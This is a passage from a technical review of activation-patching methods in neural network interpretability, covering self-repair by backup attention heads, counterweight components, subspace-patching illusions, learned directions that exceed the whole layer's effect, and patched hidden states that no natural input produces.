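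Vaidyanathan and colleagues found larger interactions in the same task. Patching one early head halved the effects of two later ones. Those later heads could respond to the change in the early head, whereas Kadu and colleagues set the later head's output to fixed values. The two results concern different later heads, but they are compatible if an early head mainly changes what later heads compute rather than how the rest of the network uses their output.

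### Backup components and self-repair

Model E has a counterpart in language models. In a 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small solves the task with the two names. Certain heads copy the correct name to the output, but when the researchers disabled them, other heads did much of the copying instead. McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model that year and called it the Hydra effect, though researchers now usually call it self-repair.

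*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much self-repair can hide. On average, the model scored the correct name 2.57 higher than the other name. Removing the three main heads lowered this gap only to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

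They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact network. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore removes a chosen set $K$ of main components and then looks for components that have become more important:

$$\text{growth}(u)=\mathcal E(u\mid K\text{ removed})-\mathcal E(u\mid K\text{ intact})$$

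Here $\mathcal E$ measures how much the model's output changes when the tester also removes component $u$. Measuring this for the 141 heads outside $K$ takes 284 runs per prompt, while testing every pair of heads would take 10,296.

A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact network. When Gong and colleagues removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. This removal method therefore depends on removing the right components first. In model E, removing S would reveal P, but a tester who patched S alone and saw no effect would have no particular reason to remove S first.

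The evidence outside this task is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the growth scores with each component's actual contribution to repair in 12 tests on GPT-2 small, covering four kinds of mechanism. The correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only about 0.12.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that components switch on when others fail. They argue that apparent backups are counterweights, which oppose the main signal all the time. On their account, removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like repair.

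To test this, they varied the strength $\lambda$ of the main signal instead of removing it. At $\lambda=1$ the network is intact, at 0 the signal is neutral, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite input. They propose that the contribution of a later component $r$ follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead stay flat until the signal weakened enough, then rise.

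In four language models that judged whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted their contributions at two intermediate strengths with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

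Gong and colleagues' measurements are compatible with this account. The backup heads contributed more as the researchers removed more of the main heads, which fits a line with a negative slope as well as it fits a switch. But Ahmad and colleagues studied the four larger models on only one kind of judgement.

One explanation may not cover every backup head. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the main heads, the effects of three of the known backups barely changed, while the effect of another grew from 0.05 to 0.31.

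The answer matters to a tester because a counterweight usually has an effect in the intact network, unless $\text{own}_r$ and $\gamma_r$ cancel. When it has an effect, patching it alone can reveal it, as with the units in model D. Patching a dormant backup alone would not reveal it, as with the units in model E.

### Dormant pathways

Many features do not correspond to single hidden units, so testers often patch a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the tester changes the layer's values $h$ to match the second run's values $h'$ along $v$ only:

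$$h\;\leftarrow\;h+\big(v^\top h'-v^\top h\big)\,v$$

This can make a model appear to use a feature that it ignores. Suppose that a hidden layer has a unit $h_1$ that records the mark and a unit $h_2$ that is always 0, and that the score is $R+2h_2$. The score doesn't depend on the mark. But if we patch the direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ while switching the mark from 1 to 0, both units fall by 1/2, so $h_2$ becomes −1/2 and the score falls by 1.

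Patching the perpendicular direction, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, raises the score by 1, and patching both directions leaves it unchanged. These are the same results as for S and P in model D, although this model has no real routes that cancel.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this illusion. The direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the feature but has no effect on the output, and a dormant part, which could affect the output but doesn't vary. Patching uses the variation in the disconnected part to activate the dormant one.

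They found an example in GPT-2 small. They swapped the order of the two names at the start of the sentence and looked for a direction that carries that order. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction would leave the model with no preference on average.

| Location | Everything there | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
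|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Combined output of layers up to 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The learned direction seemed important among the neurons in layer 8, but removing its disconnected part eliminated most of its effect. In the combined output, most of the effect remained after this removal, and further experiments supported the conclusion that the model uses this direction. Removing the disconnected part is therefore a useful check, at least where the tester can identify it from the network's weights.

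Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another interpretation, in which the network does contain two routes that cancel. They find this unlikely because their results suggest that such a direction exists in nearly every block of neurons between two components that communicate. Other researchers have disputed their interpretation.

### Learned directions that exceed the whole layer

Training a direction to have a large effect makes such illusions more likely. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the hidden values between the two runs, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to them. For small changes, patching all the values changes the output by $w^\top\Delta$. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the most a single direction can change it is

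$$\tfrac12\big(w^\top\Delta+\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big).$$

This is larger than $w^\top\Delta$ unless $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way. In the example with the dormant unit, $w^\top\Delta$ is 0, but the best direction has an effect of 1. The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the total effect, so one of them can exceed the total only if the others together move the output in the opposite direction.

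Tanyel and Ayvaz used 14 language models and 90 tasks to test distributed alignment search, a popular method that trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen output. Just before the output, where patching everything gives exactly the total effect, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than the total in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total, depending on the model. When they changed only the training objective, to target the total effect, the direction's effect was typically within 3.0% of the total. Most of the excess therefore came from the objective, not the network.

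In six smaller models, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching all the values at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, patching the direction changed the output even though patching all the values had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the same layer. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect, but a tester could still mistake them for evidence that the model uses the feature there.

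Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that anyone reporting the effect of patching a learned direction also report the effect of patching everything at the same location. This prevents a false alarm for the model with the dormant unit. It would also make model D look harmless, because patching S and P together has no effect.

### Hidden states that no input produces

A patched layer can contain a combination of values that the network never produces by itself. Patching S alone in model D gives S = 0 and P = 1, although the two always agree in the data. Patching the whole layer avoids this, because the new values all come from a real run, but the tester learns no more from it than from swapping the input.

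Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that it is hard to patch hidden units without producing unnatural values. Suppose a layer has two units whose values always lie within a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. One input gives the point $(r,0)$ and another gives $(0,r)$. Taking the first unit from the first input and the second unit from the other gives $(r,r)$, which is $\sqrt2\,r$ from the origin and so outside the circle. They prove that, with enough patches, the same happens for almost any shape except a box aligned with the units. They also found unnatural hidden values in experiments with three common methods.

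Such values are often harmless, since the unnatural part can't affect the output if the later layers don't respond to it. But Grant and colleagues also construct a small network where adding the average difference between two classes changes the decision as intended. In one case, the decision changes only because the patch activates a unit that is inactive for every natural input. A tester would wrongly conclude that the patch had worked through the network's usual pathway.

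Effects of this kind can also depend on the context, so a patch that works in one set of tests may behave differently in another. In an extended version of the network, the patched input gets the intended class while a context value is below 0.75. Above 0.75 it gets a third class, which natural inputs get only when the context value is above 1. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched values depart from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts. They also propose a training penalty that keeps patched values closer to natural ones, but a hidden route may still become active.

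The most direct way to check whether a model ignores a feature is to look for an input that produces the patched state. In model D, an image with the second trace but no mark sets S to 0 and P to 1, and the score changes just as it did under patching. In the model with the dormant unit, $h_2$ is 0 for every input, so the effect appears only when someone edits the hidden layer.
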